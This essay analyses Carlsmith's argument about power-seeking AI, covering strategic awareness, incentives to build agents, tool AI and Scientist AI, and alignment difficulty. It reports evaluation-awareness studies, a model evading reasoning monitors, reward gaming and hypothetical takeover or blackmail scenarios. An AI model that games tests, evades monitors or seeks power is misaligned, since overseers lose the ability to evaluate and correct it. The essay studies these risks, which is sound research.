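Carlsmith requires models that are "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" to represent different forms of power over people and the real world, but he does not say how broad they must be.

An agent that manages a company's computers may know exactly what an administrator's password would let it do, and what would happen if it locked out the engineer who can stop it. It can then answer both test questions well within the network. But it may not know that the engineer could cut the power to the building, or that the company would call the police. An agent would need to understand budgets, contracts and the board of directors to control the company, and also courts, armies and what the public will tolerate to control a country.

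If a system only has to understand a network, more systems qualify and the timelines premise becomes more probable. The disempowerment premise becomes less probable, because many of the added systems would not know how to keep their power once people outside the network responded. Requiring an understanding of whole countries has the opposite effects, but it excludes systems that could be dangerous together. Thousands of agents that each seized one network could do enormous damage without any of them understanding national politics, and Carlsmith's premises cover the combined damage from all power-seeking systems.

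A poor understanding of power can also make a system more likely to try to take it. In the framework of Carlsmith's 2025 essay, whether an AI tries to take power depends partly on its own estimate of its chance of success. An agent that doesn't know the police exist may attempt a takeover that a better-informed agent would recognise as hopeless. Such failures would be among the warning incidents that Carlsmith hoped for, so a world full of badly informed planners might have more incidents but be less likely to lose control permanently.

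Thorstad and Lifland therefore had good reason to ask for a clearer account of strategic awareness. Each had to estimate how likely APS systems were by 2070, and a reviewer who pictures the network agent is forecasting a much earlier event than one who pictures a system that understands governments.

### One condition instead of two

In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel called it inelegant to have three conditions that each need a long explanation. His merged test requires only that a system can accurately predict that certain actions would give it great and lasting power over its users.

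The word "accurately" makes capability part of Garfinkel's test, because a system can't accurately predict that an action would give it lasting power unless the action really would. The invoice agent fails this test if it understands its shutdown perfectly and correctly concludes that it can't prevent the shutdown or gain power by other means. It may still be strategically aware by Carlsmith's definition, which requires only that the agent's models get the consequences right.

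Garfinkel also liked how his definition describes the problem facing developers, who may have to build systems that can figure out how to seize power but choose not to. Carlsmith agreed that it describes this problem well, but still objected that the definition drops the 2021 standard and includes systems that only answer questions.

Without the 2021 standard, better defences would make the timelines premise less probable, because fewer systems would have a route to lasting power. They would make the disempowerment premise more probable, because every system that qualified would already have such a route. Including systems that only answer questions in the definition would make the timelines premise more probable. It would also make the alignment-difficulty premise less probable, since it is comparatively easy to stop a system from seeking power if it isn't pursuing anything. Together, the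 two changes could make the timelines premise either more or less probable.

Elsewhere in the same review, Garfinkel summarised Carlsmith's argument using a slightly different definition, in which the system makes its predictions "when engaged in planning". This wording partly answers the objection about question-answering systems, but whether a system qualifies still depends on the world's defences. The phrase "its users" in the shorter definition is also a problem, because a personal assistant with one user might correctly predict that it could blackmail her for years using her private messages. This would give it lasting power over all its users without threatening humanity.

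Capability and awareness overlap in Carlsmith's version too. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* assumes that a system better than the best humans at military, business and political strategy could model power accurately, so awareness follows from capability. This is reasonable for strategists but less convincing for a system that qualifies as advanced by being superhuman at engineering, since someone can design excellent turbines without understanding how governments fall. A separate awareness condition would still exclude some specialists of that sort.

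### Knowledge from the training data

Strategic awareness was a hard condition for game-playing programs and self-driving cars to meet, because engineers would have had to deliberately give them a model of politics.

Language models acquire this knowledge even if nobody sets out to teach it. Their training text includes server manuals, histories of coups, reports of fraud trials, novels in which computers resist being switched off, and papers on instrumental convergence. Learning how the things described in these texts work helps a model predict the text better. Before anyone gives the model a goal, it can already explain how a stolen password could be used and why an agent might try to avoid shutdown.

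If strategic awareness only means being able to answer questions about power, nearly every large language model has it. Requiring it in addition to capability and planning then excludes almost no systems, so it barely changes the probability of the timelines premise. A forecaster who reads the condition this way, but had lowered their probability for that premise because awareness seemed like an additional obstacle, should reverse most of that reduction.

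Carlsmith's own reading is stricter because it requires the system to plan with the same models. Engineers can sometimes separate knowledge from planning. A warehouse robot might use a language model to talk to staff while a separate program plans its route from a map of the shelves, so the language model's information about power cannot affect the route. In a language-model agent, the same network usually contains the knowledge and writes the plans, so the agent can probably use that knowledge in planning. This does not prove that it does, since models sometimes contain information without using it, as in Ma and Rui's experiments with couplets.

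Keeping this knowledge out of a system altogether would be difficult. In his summary of the argument, Garfinkel gives the example of an autonomous weapon that has to predict the important effects of its actions, including deaths. It may be hard to build one that can do this but can't predict that killing its overseer would stop the overseer from shutting it down. Garfinkel thought strategic awareness would probably be very hard to prevent if planning emerges during training. He was less sure that threatening forms of it were unavoidable if engineers build the planning process deliberately, but he still expected avoiding them to be very difficult.

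Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that people can probably get a large amount of useful intellectual work from AIs that lack the relevant kinds of awareness, and that limiting awareness is one way developers could reduce the risk. Training AIs on most of the internet increases their awareness.

### Can models tell when someone is testing them?

Most recent experiments on situational awareness concern only one part of it, evaluation awareness, which is the ability to tell a test from real use. Developers rely on tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and the results may mislead them if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

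Early evidence came in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus speculated during a retrieval task that someone had inserted a passage as a joke or to check whether it was paying attention. That year, Laine and colleagues also published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which covered seven components of situational awareness. In one part, models had to classify short excerpts as coming from a test or from real use.

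In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a larger benchmark of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to tell tests from real use. They scored the models with AUROC, a standard measure of the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

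Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated the method in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model reads a transcript and then answers up to five questions about it, such as whether it looks like part of a benchmark. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model from a list of 20, because questions that work well on one model can produce results close to guessing on another.

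All 12 models did much better than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest, at 0.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.89. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested had the best score.

Some of what the models detect may have little to do with testing. In a separate experiment, six models judged conversations from real use, and on average they labeled them as tests about half the time. Every model rated the conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the model that wrote the conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in the answers, mainly because of differences in writing style, when ideally it would account for none.

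The wording of the question can also reverse the answer. GPT-5.4 read transcripts from two benchmarks built from practical work. When asked about the motive behind the interaction, it almost always chose a practical task over an assessment, but when asked where the same transcripts came from, it answered that they came from a test at least 89% of the time. Both answers are defensible because these tests consist of realistic tasks, but together they make it hard to say simply whether the model can tell it is in a test.

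These scores measure whether models can recognise a test when someone asks them, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. The limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has established.

### What models do with the knowledge

Some models mention, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs that tested for scheming. Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. The model may have recognised more tests, or it may have become more inclined to say when it did.

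Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise a test and write nothing about it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware of them. The remarks alone can make a test hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model so often wrote that it might be in a test.

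That study also looked for test awareness inside six models by training simple classifiers on their internal activity. At each model's best layer, the classifier scored above 0.7 at separating test prompts from real ones. That score is modest, and a classifier might be picking up differences in wording that the model never connects with testing. Several other studies provide stronger evidence. When researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal activity associated with test awareness, models' behaviour on safety-related tasks changed, so the knowledge does influence what they do. This influence need not involve planning, just as a driver who sees a police car may slow down out of habit, without working out what a fine would cost.

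Reasoning about grades is closer to planning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for when a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. A model that does this and then chooses its answer accordingly uses knowledge of its own situation to predict the results of its output. Li and colleagues cite research finding that such reasoning appeared in OpenAI's o3 purely from reinforcement learning on capabilities, so developers may produce this use of situational awareness unintentionally.

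OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI had already found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes experiments in which the model sometimes evaded monitoring when researchers pushed it to. These results show that the model can use information about its overseers to reach a goal, but not how often it would adopt that goal by itself.

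By late 2026, leading models have considerable situational awareness, and some use it when planning, at least where grades are concerned. Predicting a grade is a much narrower task than predicting the effects of gaining control of a company or resisting shutdown, so these results support a loose reading of strategic awareness better than a strict one. A model could also meet the strict reading without recognising any tests. Evaluation awareness matters more for the alignment-difficulty premise, because a system that recognises tests can look safer to its developers than it is.

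### Considering a plan to take power

Carlsmith's 2025 essay adds a requirement that the 2021 definition lacks. The system's search for plans must include one that involves seeking power in an unintended way. Even a planner with all the relevant knowledge may never consider such a plan, either because it overlooks an option it would have liked or because it skips options it would have rejected anyway.

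Garfinkel suggested how training could produce the second kind of omission. If developers consistently penalise violence and coercion, a system may come to rate such actions very badly whatever else they would achieve. The worse it has rated a type of action in the past, the less often it should consider it. Carlsmith thought this might work, and called it one of his main sources of optimism, but was unsure whether the aversion would survive large increases in capability.

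Garfinkel and Carlsmith also discussed the couch potato, who stays at home playing video games and has no interest in running anything. Both accepted that he is a strategically aware planner. He knows that money and influence would be useful, and he can plan a trip to the gym before deciding against it. Garfinkel offered him as evidence that a planner can understand power and still be harmless. Carlsmith replied that even a couch potato would probably do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so his lack of interest in power depends partly on how much effort gaining it would take.

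Counting a system as APS only if it considers taking power would exclude most of the harmless systems that could seek power but have no inclination to. The timelines premise would then be less probable and the power-seeking premise more probable, because every remaining system would already be considering taking power. Carlsmith's 2021 definition includes these harmless systems, so anyone using it has to account for them when estimating the probabilities of the later premises.

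## Does the incentive to build such systems depend on how agency is defined?

The incentives premise is that people will have strong reasons to build APS systems once engineers know how. Carlsmith assumes that people will have strong incentives to automate research, strategy, persuasion and similar skills, so the open question is whether planning and strategic awareness will come with those skills. A company that wants a better turbine, for example, may not care whether a planner or a set of specialised programs designed it.

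### Three routes to planners

Carlsmith expects APS systems mainly because planning and awareness are useful. Choosing actions by their predicted results works in many settings, and it helps most in complex, unfamiliar ones that leave little room for trial and error. Planning helps with launching a product, running an experiment or winning a war, and with many of the smaller jobs these involve, such as deciding what information to gather. Awareness helps a system deal with people and see which routes to its objective are open. Carlsmith thinks that even a system that only makes forecasts might benefit from planning which data to examine and which lines of reasoning to follow.

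Planners may also be the cheapest systems to build with available techniques, even for tasks that don't require planning. Many useful tasks may have too little data to train a separate system for each. Developers would then want a general system that learns new tasks quickly, and training agents in varied environments and adapting them afterwards might be the best way to get one.

AI systems could also begin to plan as a by-product of becoming more sophisticated. A model trained only to predict text might start to plan internally because planning improves its predictions, and its developers might not notice. Several interacting programs could also behave together like an agent, even if nobody designed them to.

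Carlsmith gives the most weight to usefulness. If APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful for some of the tasks people want done, he would find this substantially comforting, although the other two routes could still lead to such systems.

### Flammable tables

Carlsmith uses "incentive" broadly enough to cover all three routes. Suppose people pay a lot for tables, and flammable wood is the only or cheapest material available. He would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay just as much or more for fire-resistant ones.

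The premise can therefore be true even if every company would prefer software that doesn't plan, because planners might still be the only affordable software that does the work. It would be false only if someone offered a non-APS system that did the valuable work about as well at a similar price. Someone who takes "incentive" to mean what buyers want should give the premise a lower probability than Carlsmith does, even if they agree with him about everything else.

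He doesn't specify how large the difference in price or quality must be before an incentive counts as "strong". Suppose an agent can handle an insurance claim for $1, and a set of specialised programs can do it for $1.05. Many insurers would pay the extra five cents because the programs are easier to inspect, but few would choose them at $10 per claim.

### Which kind of agency do buyers want?

| What counts as agency | What buyers would have to want | How strong the incentive looks |
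|---|---|---|
| Using tools in a loop to carry out a task | Software that does work of many steps | Strong, and visible in the market |
| Choosing actions by their predicted results while a task lasts | Software that copes with unfamiliar problems | Probably strong, unless habits or specialised programs work as well |
| Pursuing long-run goals coherently from one task to the next | Software that keeps its aims when the task is over | Unclear |

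Sales of "AI agents" are evidence mainly about the first row. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous, although one taxonomy it reproduces uses the term only for fully autonomous systems.

Autonomy is also different from planning. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability, and defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A customer who insists on approving every action may still be buying a system that plans, just as an architect still plans a house when the client approves every drawing. Autonomy also doesn't require planning, since a thermostat can run for years without anyone's approval and does not plan.

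It is less obvious that anyone wants the long-run goals in the third row. Most customers want software that finishes the job and stops. A business might give an agent a five-year growth target, but it would still want to be able to change the target a month later.

Carlsmith's broad sense of "incentive" matters most when agency is read strictly, as requiring lasting goals. If training systems to complete very long tasks also gave them lasting goals, companies would have an incentive, in his sense, to build such systems even if no customer had asked for those goals. On the strict reading, the premise depends mainly on available techniques and by-products, to which Carlsmith gave less weight than usefulness, so a forecaster who adopts that reading can't use his 80% estimate unchanged.

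### The case for building something else

Carlsmith lists several reasons why an automated economy might rely on non-APS systems. Translating languages and classifying proteins did not seem to require planning or awareness, at least at the level of performance he saw in 2021. Specialisation often makes workers more efficient, and it may do the same for programs. People may also avoid systems that plan, either because such systems are dangerous or because planning and awareness might give a system moral claims.

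He also warns that people have a poor record of predicting which abilities AI will need for a task from how humans do it. They might have expected StarCraft to require high-level planning, and driving to require a broad understanding of the situation. But AlphaStar may not plan, and the self-driving cars of 2021 had little of that understanding. Such cases are a reason to doubt that science or management requires planning. They are a weaker reason for tasks that allow little practice, such as launching a company's first product, which happens only once, because a program can play StarCraft millions of times.

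Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2012 for what he called tool AI. A tool calculates which action would best achieve some result and shows the user the answer, while an agent makes the same calculation and then acts on it. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and nothing in its design would lead it to trick a driver who prefers another. Karnofsky thought that essentially all software worked as a tool or could easily be set up to do so, and that artificial general intelligence should be pictured the same way by default.

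Tools and agents differ only in the last step, so a developer can easily turn one into the other. The boundary is also hard to define. A commenter in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* defended the distinction but admitted that making it more specific made it less credible that almost all powerful AIs would be tools. Under Carlsmith's definition, even a system that can only answer questions may be a planner, so some of Karnofsky's tools might qualify.

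Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes the more ambitious case that "comprehensive AI services" could together do anything a general agent could. He observes that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. Society needs a way to keep adding services, and developing new AI systems can itself be a service that AI increasingly automates.

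In this picture, developers can test each component separately, have independent systems check one another's work, and limit the information each one receives. Combining all these abilities in a single self-modifying agent would be harder and riskier, with no obvious reward. Drexler therefore calls the practical incentives for developing such agents "surprisingly weak".

How far Drexler's argument undermines the incentives premise depends on how agency is defined. Drexler mainly targets self-improving agents with broad goals. His services include agents with limited goals, and Carlsmith's definition requires neither self-improvement nor long-term objectives, so a Drexler-style service that plans a military campaign could be an APS system. Someone can therefore accept most of Drexler's argument and still give the premise a high probability under Carlsmith's definition, but not under a strict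 one. Drexler also sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects people to build general agents unless they are actively prevented, because so many want to.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who leads research at the nonprofit LawZero, proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). The system would develop theories to explain its data and use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. It would help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and assist research on safer AI. Bengio and his colleagues argue that its predictions could be used to design experiments, so automating science would not require agents trained by reinforcement learning.

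Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how training would work. The data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. Under stated assumptions, they prove a limit on the risk:

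P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

The possible predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, and *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training has favoured any of them. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, but they have not measured them. The result doesn't cover agents that people build on top of the predictor.

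To weaken the incentives premise, the predictor must be a good substitute for an agent as well as safe. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said he didn't expect training to cost much more than it does now, since it would use the same kinds of network and raw data. But a developer who used the predictor to monitor an existing agent might have to pay for two large models, which would roughly double the computing cost.

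Customers may also want an agent. The 2025 paper acknowledges that someone could convert the system into one by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and telling it what happened after each action. Bengio now wants to make a version of this conversion safe. He told 80,000 Hours that the world is "demanding and building" agents, and that an agentic Scientist AI is the next step after the guardrail. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also describes agentic extensions as a direction of current research.

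This change of plan is good evidence for the incentives premise because it comes from the best-known advocate of the alternative. If the new design works, Scientist AI would count against Carlsmith's alignment-difficulty premise instead of his incentives premise, because a capable agent built from an honest predictor could be an APS system.

That success is uncertain. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the method would fall short in practice and in theory, and that a successful version would run into the same kinds of alignment failure as agents. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports the criticism that the proposal may arrive too late to matter because leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

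### Why tools might become agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replies to Karnofsky that agents will beat tools economically and intellectually.

The economic argument is that human involvement causes delay. A person who has to approve each of a trading program's decisions slows it down, so the better the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Human steps slow down research projects in the same way. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, the human partners at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misplaced click.

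This argument is strongest for fast, repeated decisions. If a business plan takes six months to carry out, a manager who spends a day reviewing it adds less than 1% to the total time. Drexler argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, which is plausible if speed is the only consideration. Gwern's chess example suggests a different reason to hand them over, which is that the machine may make better decisions.

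Gwern's intellectual argument is that the ability to choose actions also helps a system learn and think. Such a system can decide which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and what to look up. He adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by only giving answers, so with enough training the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool.

But an option that is never worse in principle can still be more expensive or more dangerous. Gwern's idea of agency is also broad enough to include attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that select which pieces of the input to concentrate on. A translation program with such a mechanism makes choices in his sense, but it doesn't plan using a model of the world. Much of this second argument therefore supports the premise only if the premise is read so loosely that the systems it covers may have no tendency to seek power.

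*Tools want to become agents* offers a shorter argument that applies to real planners. Suppose a user asks an AI tool for the best plan that uses the available resources. The tool is itself one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act as an agent. The tool needs no goals of its own for this, because the user may just be following good advice.

### Useful to buyers, or better at gaining power?

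In his 2021 review, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the incentives premise the same 80% probability as Carlsmith, but he was much more optimistic about what would follow. He expected a misaligned APS system to emerge in a world already full of capable narrow AIs and language models, which people could use against it. For example, specialised cyber-defence programs might stop it from gaining power by hacking.

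Carlsmith replied in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that APS systems might be better than narrow ones at tasks that bring power, because they can carry out sophisticated plans and understand the wider situation. He found this highly plausible "but not guaranteed". He wrote that if it were false, that would be a big source of comfort and would bear on both the incentives premise and whether people could correct the problem before it led to disempowerment.

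His reply distinguishes agents' commercial advantage from their advantage in conflict. Agents might be very popular for booking travel and fixing software but no better than specialised programs at attacking or defending a computer network. The incentives premise could then be true while the disempowerment premise remained improbable. But if planning gives little advantage at anything important, both premises become less probable. A forecaster who changes their mind about the value of agency should therefore reconsider both probabilities.

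### What companies build and how much freedom users give it

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on general-purpose agents, and that competition between companies and countries was selecting for more autonomous systems. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies campaign against superintelligence, also says that laboratories are trying to make AIs agentic because users want it. The companies' own descriptions are consistent with this. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes Claude Opus 5 as built for long-running work.

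People are using these products heavily, at least in programming. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. It reports that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that on the code-sharing site GitHub, the share of projects with signs of coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. In 2021, Carlsmith gave programming as an example of work that might not require planning. Five years later, it is the field where agents have caught on most. Both can be true, since a model may write a short function without planning but still need to plan to complete a whole project.

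Users are also giving agents more freedom. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another Anthropic study, found that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not its only cause. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt more often, so some have moved from approving each step to watching for problems.

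Anthropic has since made auto mode, in which users no longer review each action, the default on most Claude Code plans. Users had been approving 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of these requests were probably for safe, routine commands, but such a high rate also suggests that people approve out of habit, much as Gwern predicted. Business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) than those who don't. This doesn't prove that auto mode causes the difference, since the most productive programmers may be the most likely to turn it on. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

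Outside programming, however, Anthropic found little use of agents, as The Decoder's title indicates. It also described a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. As an example, it cited METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, although that figure isn't directly comparable with a 45-minute run because it measures how long tasks take people. The overhang might mean that trust is lagging behind ability, in which case demand will probably grow, or that many customers don't want much autonomy.

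All these figures concern agents that carry out a task and then stop. They are strong evidence of an incentive to build agents under the loosest definition, and fairly good evidence under Carlsmith's, which includes systems that plan only when someone gives them a task. They provide almost no evidence that anyone wants an AI with lasting goals of its own.

### Where prediction may be enough

Science is the best place to look for a non-agentic alternative because Bengio proposed one for that field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers foundation models and AI agents separately in the physical, life and Earth sciences, so agents have not simply replaced other kinds of model there. A model that predicts a protein's shape or next week's weather is valuable even if people make all the decisions about how to use its predictions.

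But agents are starting to be used in science too. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes systems that propose hypotheses, design experiments, run them in automated laboratories and use the results to choose the next ones. ARIA sees these systems as early signs that discovery may accelerate, but this doesn't show that they already outperform scientists who use good predictive models.

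A fair comparison would give the same budget and scientific problem to an agent and to a team using a non-agentic predictor. If the team did as well as the agent, the case for the incentives premise would be weaker in that field. It could still be strong in others, because the premise doesn't require APS systems to outperform the alternatives in every field. Carlsmith expected any APS systems to exist alongside a wide variety of non-APS ones.

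## Does a stricter definition make alignment look harder?

Strong demand for planners is dangerous only if it is hard to build planners that won't seek power. Carlsmith gave this premise, alignment difficulty, a 40% probability. He chose the planning and awareness conditions to pick out the kind of thinking that arguments about the usefulness of power apply to. A critic may therefore suspect that he built part of his conclusion into the definition. A stricter definition, which requires more of that thinking, makes it easier to conclude that APS systems are hard to keep from seeking power.

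Suppose, to take an extreme case, that "APS system" meant any system that will seek power in unintended ways once people deploy it. The alignment-difficulty premise would then be true by definition, because nobody could build an APS system that didn't seek power in this way, but it would be no evidence about how hard the engineering is. All the uncertainty would move to the first two premises: whether people will be able to build such systems, and whether they will have strong incentives to. Similarly, if a dog counts as a guard dog only if it bites children, then guard dogs are unsafe around children by definition, but whether the neighbours own one is an open question.

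Carlsmith's definition does this only in part, by requiring that systems can recognise that power would be useful. He told Garfinkel in *Alignment report reviewer questions* that this was intentional. The requirement is legitimate as long as the forecaster gives the first two premises correspondingly lower probabilities.

### What the definition does not supply

A system that understands that power is useful may still have no reason to seek it. To get from the definition to the premise that alignment is difficult, Carlsmith also has to argue that developers will struggle to give such systems the right objectives, and he describes two difficulties they would face.

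One difficulty is that developers often train a system on a proxy, which usually matches what they want but can diverge from it. An AI that earned points for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another, trained on human ratings to grasp an object, learned to place its hand so that it only appeared to the human to be grasping the object.

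The other difficulty is that a system can learn the wrong objective even when the training signal is exactly right. Developers mostly search for a system that performs well and do not set its objectives directly. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, a system may learn to look for green arrows, and in a new maze where the arrow is somewhere else, it will go to the arrow instead of the exit.

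None of these examples requires strategic awareness, so this part of the argument depends little on how strict the definition is. The definition matters more for testing, since a planner that understands its situation may behave well during tests so that it gets deployed.

Even systems that don't plan can have this problem. Carlsmith recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from reproducing too fast. Ofria measured each new mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing while they were in it. They did this without planning, but it took many generations of mutation and selection. A planner might do it on the first attempt, leaving its developers no earlier failures to notice.

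### Agency, motivation and incentives

In 2025, Carlsmith set out three groups of prerequisites for the kind of power-seeking that worries him. His 2021 definition contains most of the first group, some of the second and none of the third.

| Prerequisites | What they require | Does the 2021 definition require this? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The system plans, its plans drive what it does in the case at hand, it carries them through, and it considers a plan for gaining power | Mostly, but a system that plans only sometimes, or never considers such a plan, still counts |
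| Motivation | The system cares at least a little about causing certain outcomes, over a period long enough to gain power and use it | Partly, since it must have objectives, but they may concern only the next five minutes |
| Incentive | Seeking power is the system's best option overall, judged by what it cares about | No |

The time requirement in the motivation group has no fixed length. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computing power, but it may not have time to break into another computer and use it. A faster system could do more in the same ten minutes, so a time limit that makes one system safe may not be enough for another.

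Later in the essay, Carlsmith says that by "AI agents" he means, by default, systems that meet both the agency and the motivation prerequisites, which he calls the dangerous type. This definition suits an essay about keeping dangerous agents under control. But his 40% estimate for alignment difficulty covered a broader class that includes planners with only short-term aims, so it would be a mistake to combine it with the 2025 meaning of "agent".

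The incentive group is where Carlsmith thinks he had previously been too vague. It is not enough that power would be of some use to a system. The system has to prefer its best plan for gaining power to its best alternative, taking everything into account. His framework can be written roughly as a formula, in which a system seeks power if:

*p* × (*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*) × *F* > *S*

Here *p* is the system's estimate of its chance of success, *A* is how much it values the power it would gain (ambition), *I* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain that power (inhibition), *F* is how bad it would find a failed attempt, and *S* is how much it values the best option that doesn't involve seeking power.

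Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She would have to lie, steal and live under a false identity, and she has a 50% chance of getting away with it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she values the money at 100 and keeping her job at 10, that having to lie and steal reduces the value of success by 30, and that failure has a value of −80. The expected value of the theft is then 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 80 = −5, so she stays at work. If her chance of success rises to 90% and her motives stay the same, the expected value is 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 80 = 55, so she steals.

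The incentive depends on the company's security as well as the employee. If a definition included the incentive, better defences would change which systems count, which is the same drawback that Garfinkel's merged test has.

Carlsmith thinks systems will meet the agency and motivation prerequisites, or something close to them, by default. He finds the case for the incentive prerequisites much less clear, even for superintelligent agents. The classic argument for these relies on the assumption that the AI can take over the world very easily and in many different ways. In the formula, *p* is then close to 1, so the fear of failure hardly matters, and *I* is close to 0, because the system can probably find a route it doesn't object to. The result then depends on whether *A* is greater than *S*, and almost any interest in more power could be enough.

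A stricter capability condition can also make alignment look harder. Defining the relevant systems as ones that could easily conquer the world removes two of the main reasons they might not try, but it also requires a lower estimate of the probability that such systems will exist. Carlsmith sets a low bar for capability, so those reasons still apply to the systems he considers.

An agent might choose not to take over the world even if it could do so very easily. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith's earlier version of the list, gives the example of someone who cares about spending the next week with his family and about making one paperclip. Taking over the world would let him check repeatedly that the paperclip exists, but it would take a month of hacking and construction away from home. Although he cares about an outcome and has enough time, he would rather stay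 at home and be slightly less sure about the paperclip.

### Writing long-run aims into the definition

A constructed example illustrates the effect of moving a motivation condition into the definition. In it, the first two premises are both true in 52% of futures, as in Carlsmith's estimate. In half of those futures, the APS systems that people have reason to build have long-run aims, and the probability of alignment difficulty is 70%. In the other half, their aims are all short-term, and the probability is 10%. The average is 40%, which also matches Carlsmith's estimate.

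Now suppose a forecaster decides that only systems with long-run aims count as APS systems.

| | Any aims | Long-run aims required |
|---|---|---|
| Premises 1 and 2 both true | 52% | 26% |
| Alignment difficulty, given both | 40% | 70% |
| First three premises all true | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| All six, with the later premises unchanged | 5.1% | 4.5% |

The estimated probability that alignment is difficult rises from 40% to 70%, although nobody has learned anything new about alignment. The chance that the first three premises are all true falls by 2.6 percentage points because the stricter definition excludes futures in which systems with short-term aims are hard to align. If the timelines estimate stays at 65%, the combined probability of the first two premises falls only because the incentives estimate drops from 80% to 40%.

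As in the example with three possible futures, a forecaster can go wrong by changing one figure and forgetting the rest. If a forecaster pictures systems with long-run aims when judging alignment, but leaves the joint probability of the first two premises at 52%, the first three premises come to 52% × 70%, or 36.4%. All six then come to about 9%, nearly double the right answer. The mistake is easy to make because the word "agent" suggests lasting goals to many people.

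The table's last row assumes that the later premises are equally likely in both kinds of future. This is doubtful, because systems with short-term aims have less reason to keep power once they have it. If the excluded cases led to catastrophe only 5% of the time, instead of about 25%, they would contribute roughly a tenth of a percentage point to the overall figure. To keep that figure consistent, the forecaster would have to slightly raise the probabilities of the later premises for the remaining systems.

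The choice of definition also determines which premise a success in safety research would weaken. In 2021, Carlsmith listed short-term objectives as one way to make APS systems safer, since a system with such objectives has less reason to deceive people or gather resources for later. If this works and the systems are still useful, the alignment-difficulty premise becomes less probable. Under the definition that requires long-run aims, the same systems are not APS systems. The success would instead weaken the incentives premise, because developers would have a good substitute for APS systems.

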